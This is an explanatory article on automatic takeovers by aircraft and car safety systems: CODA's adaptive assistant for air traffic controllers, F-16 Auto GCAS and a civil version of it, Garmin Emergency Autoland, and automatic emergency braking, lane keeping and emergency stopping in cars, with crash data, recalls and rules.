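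Performance did not change measurably around the switches. The software averaged scores over five seconds, which may have hidden brief lapses, or people may have kept up their performance by trying harder. Pupil size is an imperfect measure of effort. Pupils should widen with effort, but in the same experiment the left pupil was slightly wider on average during light work (3.45 mm) than during heavy work (3.40 mm). A sudden change on the screen might also widen the pupils for a few seconds simply because it is noticeable.

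If adjusting to a change really takes half a minute, short spells of automation are a bad idea. In Bailey and colleagues' first experiment, the tracking stayed automatic for an average of ten seconds at a time, so students would have faced the next change before they had adjusted to the last one. This could explain why help tied to their own brain signals made so little difference, and why the longer spells in Kaber and Endsley's experiment were more useful.

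### An assistant for air traffic controllers

Designers can reduce unnecessary switching by making the system slow to change modes. CODA, a European research project, took this approach with a digital assistant for air traffic controllers. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe the assistant's three modes in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. In the first, the assistant only gives information. In the second, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In the third, it takes the task, tells the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

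The assistant chooses a mode from three things: the traffic, the number of routine tasks waiting, and the controller's mental state. It rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

score = weight for now × current rating + weight for later × predicted rating

The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and about to become high scores 2.5. The assistant uses the highest of the three scores and moves to a more active mode only if that score stays above a threshold for a set time. It moves back only if the score falls below a lower threshold and stays there. Without the gap between the two thresholds, a score hovering around 2.5 could make the assistant take and return the same task repeatedly.

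Because sensors can be unreliable, the assistant may not take tasks without approval if the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or too uncertain. Whatever the estimate, Veyrié and colleagues restrict the assistant to routine work, such as preparing a change of transponder code, and exclude anything that keeps aircraft apart. A speed change may be eligible if its purpose is to smooth the flow of traffic, but not if it is to prevent a conflict.

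The project tested a prototype in Madrid in March 2025, and *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) summarises the results. Four controllers handled simulated traffic that rose gradually, fell gradually or came in two sudden bursts. The prototype was simpler than the full design and assigned whole flights to an AI. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposed assignment. At the higher level, the system assigned flights without approval, but the controller could take them back.

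Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the aircraft the AI was handling.

CODA's notice about its final validation report, which also covers earlier tests, lists workload among the improvements. The two accounts may refer to different measures or different tests. With four controllers, neither a small improvement nor none at all would mean much. The reduction in conflicts is more interesting because conflicts are a more direct measure of safety than a questionnaire, but Bonelli gives no numbers for it.

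### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments knew that the automation would keep changing, and had usually practised with it minutes earlier. A pilot may fly for years before an emergency system first takes over, and could lose the aircraft by reacting badly. Participants who went through several handoffs in ten minutes, with no aircraft at risk, are a poor guide to how that pilot will react.

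Small experiments are also unlikely to reveal rare harm. The Army pilots completed 96 sessions in total. Even if none had included a takeover that would have been dangerous in a real aircraft, by a standard rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 96, or about 3% of sessions. An airline could not accept a rate close to that. To rule out a rate of one dangerous takeover in a thousand sessions, an experiment would need thousands of sessions.

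All the evidence in favour of voluntary handoffs comes from people who were awake and able to answer, so it does not apply to a pilot who has blacked out. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision or loss of control, and would give the pilot a clear explanation and a quick way to take over again.

Many cases fall between a busy pilot and an unconscious one, and the system may not be able to tell which it is dealing with. It could give notice and then act unless the operator objects. An alert operator could then refuse, and an unresponsive one would still get help, but an overloaded operator might miss the notice and lose a task without realising it. The Army study did not include this arrangement. CODA's prototype included it at its higher level of autonomy, but Bonelli does not report separate results for it.

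## What have automatic takeovers in aircraft shown?

Evidence about real rescues has to come from aircraft in service. Auto GCAS has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Garmin's newer Emergency Autoland can land a small aircraft if the pilot becomes unable to fly. It first landed an aircraft outside testing in December 2025, with two conscious pilots on board.

### Waiting until the last moment

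Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with its terrain map throughout a flight. If a collision is imminent, the system on an F-16 always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear.

How long the system can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. At constant speed, the height lost in pulling out of a dive is:

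height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, γ the angle of the dive and n the strength of the pull (5 for a 5 g pull). An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull takes about 135 metres of height, so it can start as late as 1.3 seconds before impact, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the pull. A 2 g pull takes more than 500 metres and has to start about five seconds before impact, when many alert pilots would still be about to pull up themselves.

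Because the system waits this long, it doesn't have to judge the pilot's state of mind. An earlier trigger would have to distinguish pilots who have lost track of the ground from those diving on purpose, which fighter pilots often do. But a pilot who has been confused for half a minute gets no help until the confusion is nearly fatal.

The designers gave the system three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The software therefore switches itself off if it can't confirm that its sensors are correct about which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up based on bad data could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if it can't be sure that a collision is imminent. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, explains this restraint by noting that pilots turn off a system that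 keeps interrupting them, which leaves them without its protection.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives a total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated. An older AFRL article listed 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020, so the three figures look like one running total at different times.

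Investigators can use the recording from the pilot's head-up display to check whether the automatic system saved an aircraft. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, quotes an instructor who watched a student's F-16 pull out of a dive and could not tell whether the student or the system had done it. The recording showed that the student had lost consciousness and the system had engaged. Cases with a conscious pilot are harder to classify because the pilot might have pulled up in the last fraction of a second without the system.

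A count of saves leaves out needless pull-ups, and a success rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many times the system should have acted. AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions and that such collisions account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths (0.98 × 0.75).

The VAIL guide even says that F-16s have not had a single accident of this kind since the Air Force installed the system. That can't be true of every F-16, because an F-16C crashed in Michigan in December 2020 after its pilot entered cloud and became disoriented. The pilot did not try to eject, and the U.S. Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) estimated that the aircraft had at times pointed straight down and reached 600 knots.

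This crash was a failure of Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had the system and it was working. The board found that the pilot failed to recover from disorientation, but this does not show whether either was true. The claim in AFRL's article is narrower than the one in the VAIL guide. A specialist quoted in the article said the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for two F-16 models, the Block 40 and Block 50.

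The Michigan crash points to a possible weakness. Auto GCAS relies on GPS to locate the aircraft on the map, and the pilot had been dealing with a GPS fault shortly before the crash. A system designed first to "do no harm" should switch off when it can't locate the aircraft. But a navigation fault also distracts the pilot, so the protection may be lost just when the pilot is more likely to need it.

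Other air forces want the system too. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster installation, and the two sides began testing new flight software in July, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel will soon fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

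Collisions between aircraft account for about 24% of F-16 losses. They are harder to prevent than crashes into the ground, which is fixed and mapped, because another fighter can turn at any moment. AFRL has developed a combined system, Auto ICAS, that also avoids other aircraft at the last instant, and it worked in flight tests in 2017. The aircraft have to keep sending each other their positions, and AFRL reported that the system was otherwise ready but lacked a suitable data link. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, has published its own requirements for automatic systems that avoid other aircraft.

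### A version for private pilots

Private pilots also fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, even with terrain alarms on board. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to approve automatic protection against such crashes for single-engine piston aircraft weighing up to 6,000 pounds. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sponsored the study, but the proposal is not FAA policy.

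Autopilots in such aircraft generally pull less than 2 g, but their low speed makes up for much of the difference. By the formula above, a light aircraft in the same 30-degree dive at 60 metres per second needs about 46 metres to pull out at 2 g, which is the height it loses in 1.5 seconds of the dive. It can't climb over a ridge as steeply as a fighter but can turn more tightly, so the software considers climbing turns to the left and right as well as a straight climb.

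LeClair and colleagues measure urgency by the time the pilot has left to start a recovery. Air Force test teams treat more than eight seconds as routine and less than 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require an automatic recovery system that they trust. For an unaware civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to take over with four to ten seconds left, based on limited flight tests. This allows more time for the recovery, but it weakens the case that the system doesn't need to judge the pilot, since a pilot with ten seconds left may be aware of the hill and about to turn.

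The roadmap treats nuisance activations, which are needless, very differently from erroneous ones, which can be dangerous. A ridge close to the intended path might cause a nuisance activation, while a mistake in the terrain map might cause an erroneous one. After an erroneous activation in clear daylight, the pilot can usually see that nothing is there and disconnect the system. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments first, and the aircraft may be turning towards a real mountain in the meantime.

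| Event | Severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | Minor | 1 in 1,000 flight hours when cruising over mountains, and up to 1 in 10 when flying continuously at the minimum clearance |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 flight hours near airports, 1 in 100,000 en route |
| Failed rescue | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |

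Most of these limits come from rules for TCAS, the airliner system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because with TCAS the pilot normally flies the manoeuvre and can ignore an instruction that is obviously wrong. Auto GCAS would already be flying the manoeuvre when the pilot noticed the mistake.

The limit for failed rescues also makes little sense per flight hour. American private aircraft had 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. Only some of these were ground collisions, so a system that failed at every rescue would fail much less than once in 1,000 hours. The limit is more useful as a share of attempted rescues, which is how LeClair and colleagues later treat it.

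They then compare the system with an average pilot who has the same time left. If one such pilot in 1,000 would crash, the system should fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that a NASA system tuned for light aircraft protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. A failure rate of 1.5% would be a huge improvement for pilots who haven't noticed a mountain, but for alert pilots who would crash only once in 1,000 times, it would be 15 times as dangerous as no help. The system compares better if it waits longer to take over, because alert pilots will usually have turned away before it acts.

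### Does the system prevent more crashes than it causes?

LeClair and colleagues combine the benefits and the harm in a risk ratio, which they also take from collision avoidance between aircraft:

risk ratio = (collisions the system isn't designed to prevent + failed rescues + collisions the system causes) ÷ collisions without the system

A ratio below 1 means flying is safer with the system. One sentence in the roadmap inverts the ratio, but the formula and the explanation that follows it use this version.

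Suppose a fleet of light aircraft would have 20 ground collisions in 10 million flight hours without the system. Two of them would happen close to a runway, where the designers have switched the protection off to avoid interrupting landings. The system fails to prevent one of the other 18. If it caused no collisions itself, three would remain, and the risk ratio would be 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15.

If dangerous erroneous activations occurred at the proposed en-route limit of 1 in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have 100 of them. The result would depend on how often pilots disconnected the system in time.

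| Dangerous activations that pilots correct | Collisions caused | Total collisions with the system | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 10 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 83% | 17 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 30 | 33 | 1.65 |

Apart from the limit, these figures are invented, but the limit itself would allow dangerous activations about as often as private aircraft now have fatal accidents of every kind. A system that barely met the limit would depend on pilots to correct most of its mistakes, even though it is meant to help pilots who are failing. A lower error rate would change the result. At one dangerous activation per million hours, there would be ten such activations, and the ratio would be 0.40 even if pilots corrected only half of them.

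The ratio also counts all collisions equally, whoever is on board. With a ratio of 0.65, the system prevents 17 collisions and causes 10, and the people in those 10 were in no danger until it acted. LeClair and colleagues think regulators should set a stricter limit for causing a collision than for failing to prevent one. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a reason why it isn't enough for designers to show that a safety system prevents crashes.

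### What 61 hours of flying can show

LeClair's team flew an experimental version on 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. It used NASA software with a commercially available autopilot and automatic throttle. The system avoided the ground when the team recreated real accidents, and the team reported few nuisance activations. They also found critical deficiencies in the software during the flights and wanted future designs to correct them.

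These tests could show that the idea works, but they were too short to show that it meets the proposed limits. By the rule of thumb used for the Army pilots' sessions, 61 hours without an erroneous activation would still be consistent with a true rate of about one every 20 hours. Ruling out a rate above one per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without one. LeClair and colleagues accept that flight tests and simulators are unlikely to be enough on their own, and call for many computer simulations with randomly varied conditions.

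Nuisance activations were much more common in a study of ordinary flights. Hook and colleagues used recorded positions from more than 8,000 flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, to check when the NASA software would have taken over. It would have done so needlessly on more than 30% of the flights, or roughly once every hour and a quarter of flying. These cases included practice emergency landings and touch-and-goes, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again. Errors in the recorded altitudes, rather than faults in the software, caused some of the activations. The two studies may also have used different versions of the software.

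Many of the needless activations happened near airports, where every normal landing involves flying towards the ground. LeClair and colleagues suggest suppressing the system strongly during take-off and landing. This should prevent many needless activations, but it also leaves pilots without protection during those phases. Any crashes during those phases count in the risk ratio as collisions that the system isn't designed to prevent.

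The roadmap also calls for a silent visual alert just before the takeover, because a spoken one would be a nuisance if the pilot was already turning away. Once the system acts, visual and spoken warnings would explain what is happening. The visual warning would stay on even if the pilot disconnected the system, so that a pilot who mistook the rescue for a fault would still know about the danger. After the rescue, the autopilot could keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, hand control back immediately, or return to its previous state.

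Existing limits on autopilot use are another obstacle. In a Piper Cherokee, a common light aircraft, pilots must switch off one Garmin autopilot below 200 feet on an approach and below 800 feet at other times. A ground-avoidance system may need the autopilot at those heights. LeClair and colleagues say that manufacturers set these limits during certification and could add an exception for emergencies.

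### The first Autoland landing

Emergency Autoland takes over for much longer than Auto GCAS and has to infer more about the pilot. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the British Civil Aviation Authority, lists three automatic triggers: loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight that the autopilot has had to level out for some time, and a long period in which the pilot does nothing. A person on board can also press a button. After an automatic trigger, the pilot typically has two minutes to cancel before the system starts flying to an airport, and can still disconnect it at any time after that.

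In a pressurised aircraft, a loss of pressure first starts an emergency descent. By default, the autopilot turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, although manufacturers can change these settings. If nobody has cancelled the descent by then, Autoland activates. It chooses a runway, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands, and brakes to a stop.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers rapidly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. According to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and that the emergency systems engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell too low. The aircraft then flew itself to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely.

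Ryan reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the crew had chosen to leave the system in control, which the operator called "conservative judgment". Early reports had wrongly said that the crew couldn't fly, because the system's radio messages during the flight referred to pilot incapacitation. The FAA confirmed that it was investigating, and said that the system had activated after the aircraft lost contact with air traffic control. Controllers therefore had both radio silence and a message suggesting that the pilots were incapacitated.

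The system detected thin air in the cabin, which can make people pass out, and nobody cancelled the takeover. It didn't measure the pilots' condition. Thin air doesn't show whether the pilots are wearing masks. The lack of a cancellation is also ambiguous, because the pilots may be unconscious or may want the system to continue.

The meaning of that silence depends on how conscious pilots use the system. Suppose that in 100 such emergencies ten crews are incapacitated and 90 are not. If only 5% of the conscious crews leave Autoland on, about 69% of its reports of incapacitation will be true (10 out of 14.5). If half leave it on as a precaution, only 18% will be true (10 out of 55). The same software's reports would therefore become less reliable as more conscious pilots trusted it enough to leave it on.

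The landing may still have been the right choice even though the message about the pilots was false. Lack of oxygen can impair judgment before people notice anything wrong, so a crew that feels fine has some reason to let the aircraft continue. But the system can't do everything a healthy crew can. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that the system can't detect other aircraft and won't follow instructions from TCAS, the collision avoidance system. It also won't abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway.

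The best route may also depend on whether the pilots are conscious. A reader replying to Ryan's article argued that the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes while crossing mountains, when it could have turned west towards lower ground and descended sooner. This is a reconstruction, not an investigator's finding. If it is right, the route would still be understandable for a system designed to reach a suitable runway with nobody at the controls, but two conscious pilots had other options.

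The radio message would be more accurate if it reported only what the system had detected, such as low cabin pressure and no response from the pilot. Controllers could clear the way just as quickly and would know the crew might still answer. The British notice tells controllers and airports to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland activates. That assumption is a sensible reason to send an ambulance, but less of a reason to stop calling the pilots.

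Garmin (2026) reported that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026. Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that the Colorado landing was still the only recorded activation outside testing. That landing shows that the whole sequence can work in a real emergency, but one success can't establish a success rate. Nobody on board was incapacitated, so the system's main purpose, landing the aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated, remains untested in service.

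That purpose matters most when there is only one pilot. In a crew of two, each pilot can ask the other a question and notice a slurred answer. For a pilot flying alone, Autoland's inactivity trigger works much like the railway devices that require a driver to respond at intervals. Inactivity alone is weak evidence that something is wrong, because a healthy pilot may have little to do while the autopilot is flying, so the two-minute chance to cancel is essential. The trigger may also miss a pilot who is confused but still pressing buttons. Passengers can press the Autoland button too, and seeing the pilot slump forward gives them better evidence than anything the automatic triggers detect.

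## What have automatic takeovers in cars shown?

Emergency Autoland has landed one aircraft outside testing. Automatic emergency braking comes with almost every new car sold in the United States, so researchers can estimate its effect from millions of crash reports. Cars also have two other kinds of automatic takeover, with different triggers.

| System | Trigger | What the car does | How the driver usually overrides it |
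|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A likely crash ahead | Warns, then brakes | Presses the accelerator firmly or steers away |
| Lane-keeping intervention | A drift towards the edge of the lane | Steers the car back, or brakes the wheels on one side | Turns the wheel or uses the turn signal |
| Emergency stopping | A driver who doesn't respond to warnings | Slows to a stop with the hazard lights on | Steers, brakes or accelerates |

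Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, often with a radar, to track vehicles and people ahead. Software divides the distance to each one by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision. When that time gets short, the car sounds a warning, then brakes if the driver doesn't react. Many cars also add force when the driver brakes too gently. Like Auto GCAS, the system responds to the coming crash without needing to detect why the driver hasn't responded.

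A lane-keeping system uses a camera to follow the painted lines and estimates when a wheel will cross one. If the driver hasn't signalled, the system treats the movement as a drift and corrects it. The correction is a soft protection, meaning the driver can override it. The United Nations regulation on steering, which many countries apply, limits the force this takes to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Lane centring, by contrast, steers continuously once the driver has switched it on.

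### Half as many rear-end crashes

The best recent evidence comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. MITRE, an independent organisation, analyses the partnership's data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes between 2016 and 2023.

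PARTS did not know how far each car had travelled, so it couldn't calculate crashes per mile. Instead it compared two kinds of crash. Emergency braking should reduce front impacts, in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. It should have little effect on rear impacts, in which someone else runs into the car, so these give a rough measure of how much the car was on the road:

reduction = 1 − (front impacts ÷ rear impacts, with the system) ÷ (front impacts ÷ rear impacts, without it)

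Suppose cars with emergency braking have 1,000 rear impacts and 400 front impacts, while cars without it have 1,000 rear impacts and 800 front impacts. The reduction in front impacts is 50%. PARTS also adjusted for differences such as driver age, weather, speed limit and model year. It used the same method for pedestrian crashes and for cars that ran off the road, comparing them with the same rear impacts.

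| System | Crashes it should prevent | All severities | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane-departure warning only | Running off the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
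| Warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Running off the road | 4% fewer | 11% fewer | 12% fewer |

The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 49.7%. The reduction was larger in newer cars, rising from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. Emergency braking was less effective in bad weather, for older drivers and in large pickups. PARTS suggests that the benefit is smaller for the worst crashes because these more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers.

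Even with a narrow interval, the estimate could be biased by a flaw in the method. If emergency braking makes a car stop suddenly, the driver behind may run into it. PARTS uses rear impacts to estimate how much cars are driven, so it would count these added impacts as extra time on the road and overestimate the benefit. If the system increased rear impacts by 10%, for example, the true reduction in front impacts would be 44% instead of 49%. PARTS cites research with mileage data that supports its choice of comparison, so the error is probably not large. But this method can't measure how many rear impacts automatic braking causes.

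The study also can't show how much automatic braking adds to a warning. Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so some of the drivers who avoided a crash may have braked because they heard it. The result supports the combination Inagaki recommended, a warning followed by automatic braking. PARTS also knew only which systems each car had when it left the factory. If some drivers had switched theirs off, the effect of a working system would be larger than the study found.

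Insurance records support the same conclusion. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of 2015 to 2023 Mazdas by an affiliate of IIHS, the insurers' safety institute. The benefits were greater in cars with more features and in cars with updated versions of those features.

### Pedestrians in the dark

The PARTS study's pedestrian result is much weaker, with an interval of 3.6% to 13.2% for the reduction in crashes. IIHS's earlier *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reported 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with the system. Part of the gap may exist because PARTS also counted cyclists and people in wheelchairs or on scooters, and because the two studies covered different cars.

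Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is known to be weaker in the dark. IIHS found that it made no difference to crash risk at night on roads without streetlights. In 2025 AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested newer cars on a track and found that night-time performance had generally improved since 2019 but still varied between models. The cars failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). High-visibility clothing sometimes made detection worse. Drivers also tend to fail in darkness and low sun, so the system is often least reliable when they need it.

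### Why lane keeping does less

Lane keeping prevented far fewer of its target crashes than emergency braking did. Warnings alone reduced them by about 2% (interval −0.5% to 4.7%, which includes zero), while warnings with lane keeping reduced them by 5.3% (3.1% to 7.4%). The two intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance and doesn't establish that acting is better than warning.

PARTS notes from earlier research that drivers use lane keeping less than the other features, and it can't prevent crashes when it is off. Its small correction may also be too weak for a car that leaves the road fast on a bend, and its camera needs visible lines. The comparison is less reliable here because cars tend to run off fast rural roads, whereas rear impacts are more typical of busy ones. PARTS also left out sideswipes, some of which lane keeping may prevent, because police reports often don't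 show which car left its lane.

### Braking for no good reason

In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles from model years 2025 and 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). The vehicles could brake suddenly when they came near something ahead. Hyundai said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* that the camera software was "conservatively tuned" to detect crashes and could brake earlier than the driver expected. Hyundai had received 376 reports by late April, including four in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, according to Consumer Reports (2026).

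If the software worked as intended, these were nuisance activations. Such activations are more serious in traffic than in an empty sky because they can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent.

Complaints about two groups of Hondas suggest that automatic emergency braking can activate by mistake. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* reports that drivers of CR-Vs and Accords described braking with nothing in their path. NHTSA opened its investigation of those models in February 2022. Honda answered that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits, according to *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, a summary of the case. NHTSA opened another investigation, into the Insight and Passport, in March 2024. The table gives the figures at the time of the Hyundai recall and when NHTSA moved each Honda case to an engineering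 analysis, the last stage before it can seek a recall.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports per 10,000 vehicles | Reported crashes | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | nearly 3 million | 1,294 | about 4 | 47 | 112 |

These are complaint rates, which may be very different from false-braking rates. Many drivers who feel a needless jolt never report it, and some who do may not have noticed a real hazard. The Hyundais had also been on the road for much less time than most of the Hondas, so their 9 reports per 10,000 vehicles came in faster than it appears from the table. Neither the complaints nor the recalls show how often the brakes came on correctly, so the share of activations that were mistakes can't be calculated from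 them.

The cars with emergency braking in the PARTS data had 115,223 front impacts. If the system really cut these by 49.1%, the same cars would have had about 226,000 without it, so it prevented about 111,000. The three groups in the table had 54 reported false-braking crashes in total. Even if only one such crash in a hundred was reported, the true number would be 5,400. The two figures cover different cars and places, and other models brake falsely too, but the gap is so wide that emergency braking has very probably prevented many more crashes than it has caused.

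A badly tuned car model still needs fixing even when the average result is good, and software updates can fix it without losing the benefit. However, repairs take time to reach everyone. In April 2024, General Motors began notifying the owners of 55,755 vehicles whose emergency braking could activate unexpectedly. Two years later, dealers had fixed 93% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026).

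### A stricter rule, and a delay

In the United States, twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of their vehicles, although no law required it. They met the last deadline this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The performance requirement was low, since a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

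NHTSA's rule, issued in May 2024, is much more demanding. Cars must avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The system must still activate at up to 90 mph. The original deadline for major carmakers was September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving it to September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the proposal is still open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline stands for now.

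NHTSA said it proposed the delay because 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact in tests at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A lawsuit and a freeze on new regulations had already made carmakers unsure of the rule's future (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA has also postponed new safety-rating tests of lane keeping and pedestrian braking from model year 2026 to 2027 (Shepardson, 2025).

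Speed makes false braking harder to avoid. To stop just short of a stationary car, the brakes have to come on no later than this:

time before impact = speed ÷ (2 × braking strength)

To avoid hitting a stopped car, a car that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, must start braking at least 0.8 seconds before it would hit at 25 mph and 2.0 seconds before at 62 mph. Few drivers still have a plan for avoiding the stopped car at 0.8 seconds, but many are about to change lanes at two seconds. An automatic system that has to avoid the crash at 62 mph must therefore brake while the driver's intentions are less clear, and it will brake needlessly more often unless its predictions also improve.

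The rule contains two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roadworks, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if its automatic braking slows it by at least 0.25 g more than the driver's own braking would. Both tests check for known causes of false alarms, but each covers only a short stretch of track, so a car that braked for nothing once every 1,000 miles would almost certainly pass. Hyundai's early braking near real objects might not appear in either test. NHTSA's new proposal asks the public for data on false braking and its dangers, which suggests that the agency lacks some of the figures it needs.

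### When the driver doesn't respond

Emergency stopping is the only one of the three systems that has to assess the driver's condition. Sensors detect hands on the steering wheel and movements of the wheel and pedals, and often a camera tracks the driver's eyes and head. None of these can identify a faint or a stroke, so the car checks for a response by sounding increasingly urgent warnings, and some cars also tug the seat belt or tap the brakes. If the driver still does nothing, the car slows to a stop, and many cars then call for help.

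Like Autoland's two-minute chance to cancel, the warnings let the driver prevent the takeover, but they allow much less time. A driver who is only looking at a phone will usually respond. Someone in a deep sleep may not, and the car can't distinguish them from someone who has fainted, but this matters little because the car needs to stop in both cases.

The clearest international requirements are in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that drive in a motorway lane without constant supervision. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it must demand that the driver take over. If nobody does, the car begins to stop, normally at least ten seconds after the demand. It must turn on the hazard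 lights and aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The newer Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance that a person must supervise throughout. It also requires escalating warnings, followed by a controlled stop if the driver stays disengaged. The United States and Canada do not apply either regulation.

A car that stops gently may still stop somewhere dangerous. At 110 km/h, braking at the UN limit stops the car in about eight seconds and 117 metres, perhaps in the fast lane of a motorway at night. Halving the braking gives following drivers twice as long to react but also doubles the distance the car travels with nobody in charge. Steering to the hard shoulder would be better, but that requires changing lanes, and a car without good rear sensors may hit someone. If lane centring is already working well, the car can usually take a few more seconds to find a better place,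 but a car that can't stay in its lane without the driver doesn't have that option.

A driver who slumps forward may also cancel an automatic takeover by accident, because many cars treat turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator as a decision to take back control. The dead-man's handle had the same flaw on trains. Requiring a more deliberate action, such as steering while looking at the road, would make accidental cancellation less likely, but it would also make it harder for a driver to cancel a mistaken takeover.

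Crash studies provide little evidence of how well these takeovers work. PARTS did not include emergency stopping, and a successful stop usually leaves no crash for the police to record. Carmakers' logs would be a better source if they recorded every activation, the driver's condition and what happened after the car stopped. They would also need to count needless stops, because a list of rescues alone would have the same gap as the Air Force's list of F-16 saves.

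### Asleep with the assistance on

In two incidents in 2026, drivers were reportedly asleep in Teslas while the company's Full Self-Driving feature was on. Despite its name, the feature is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise.

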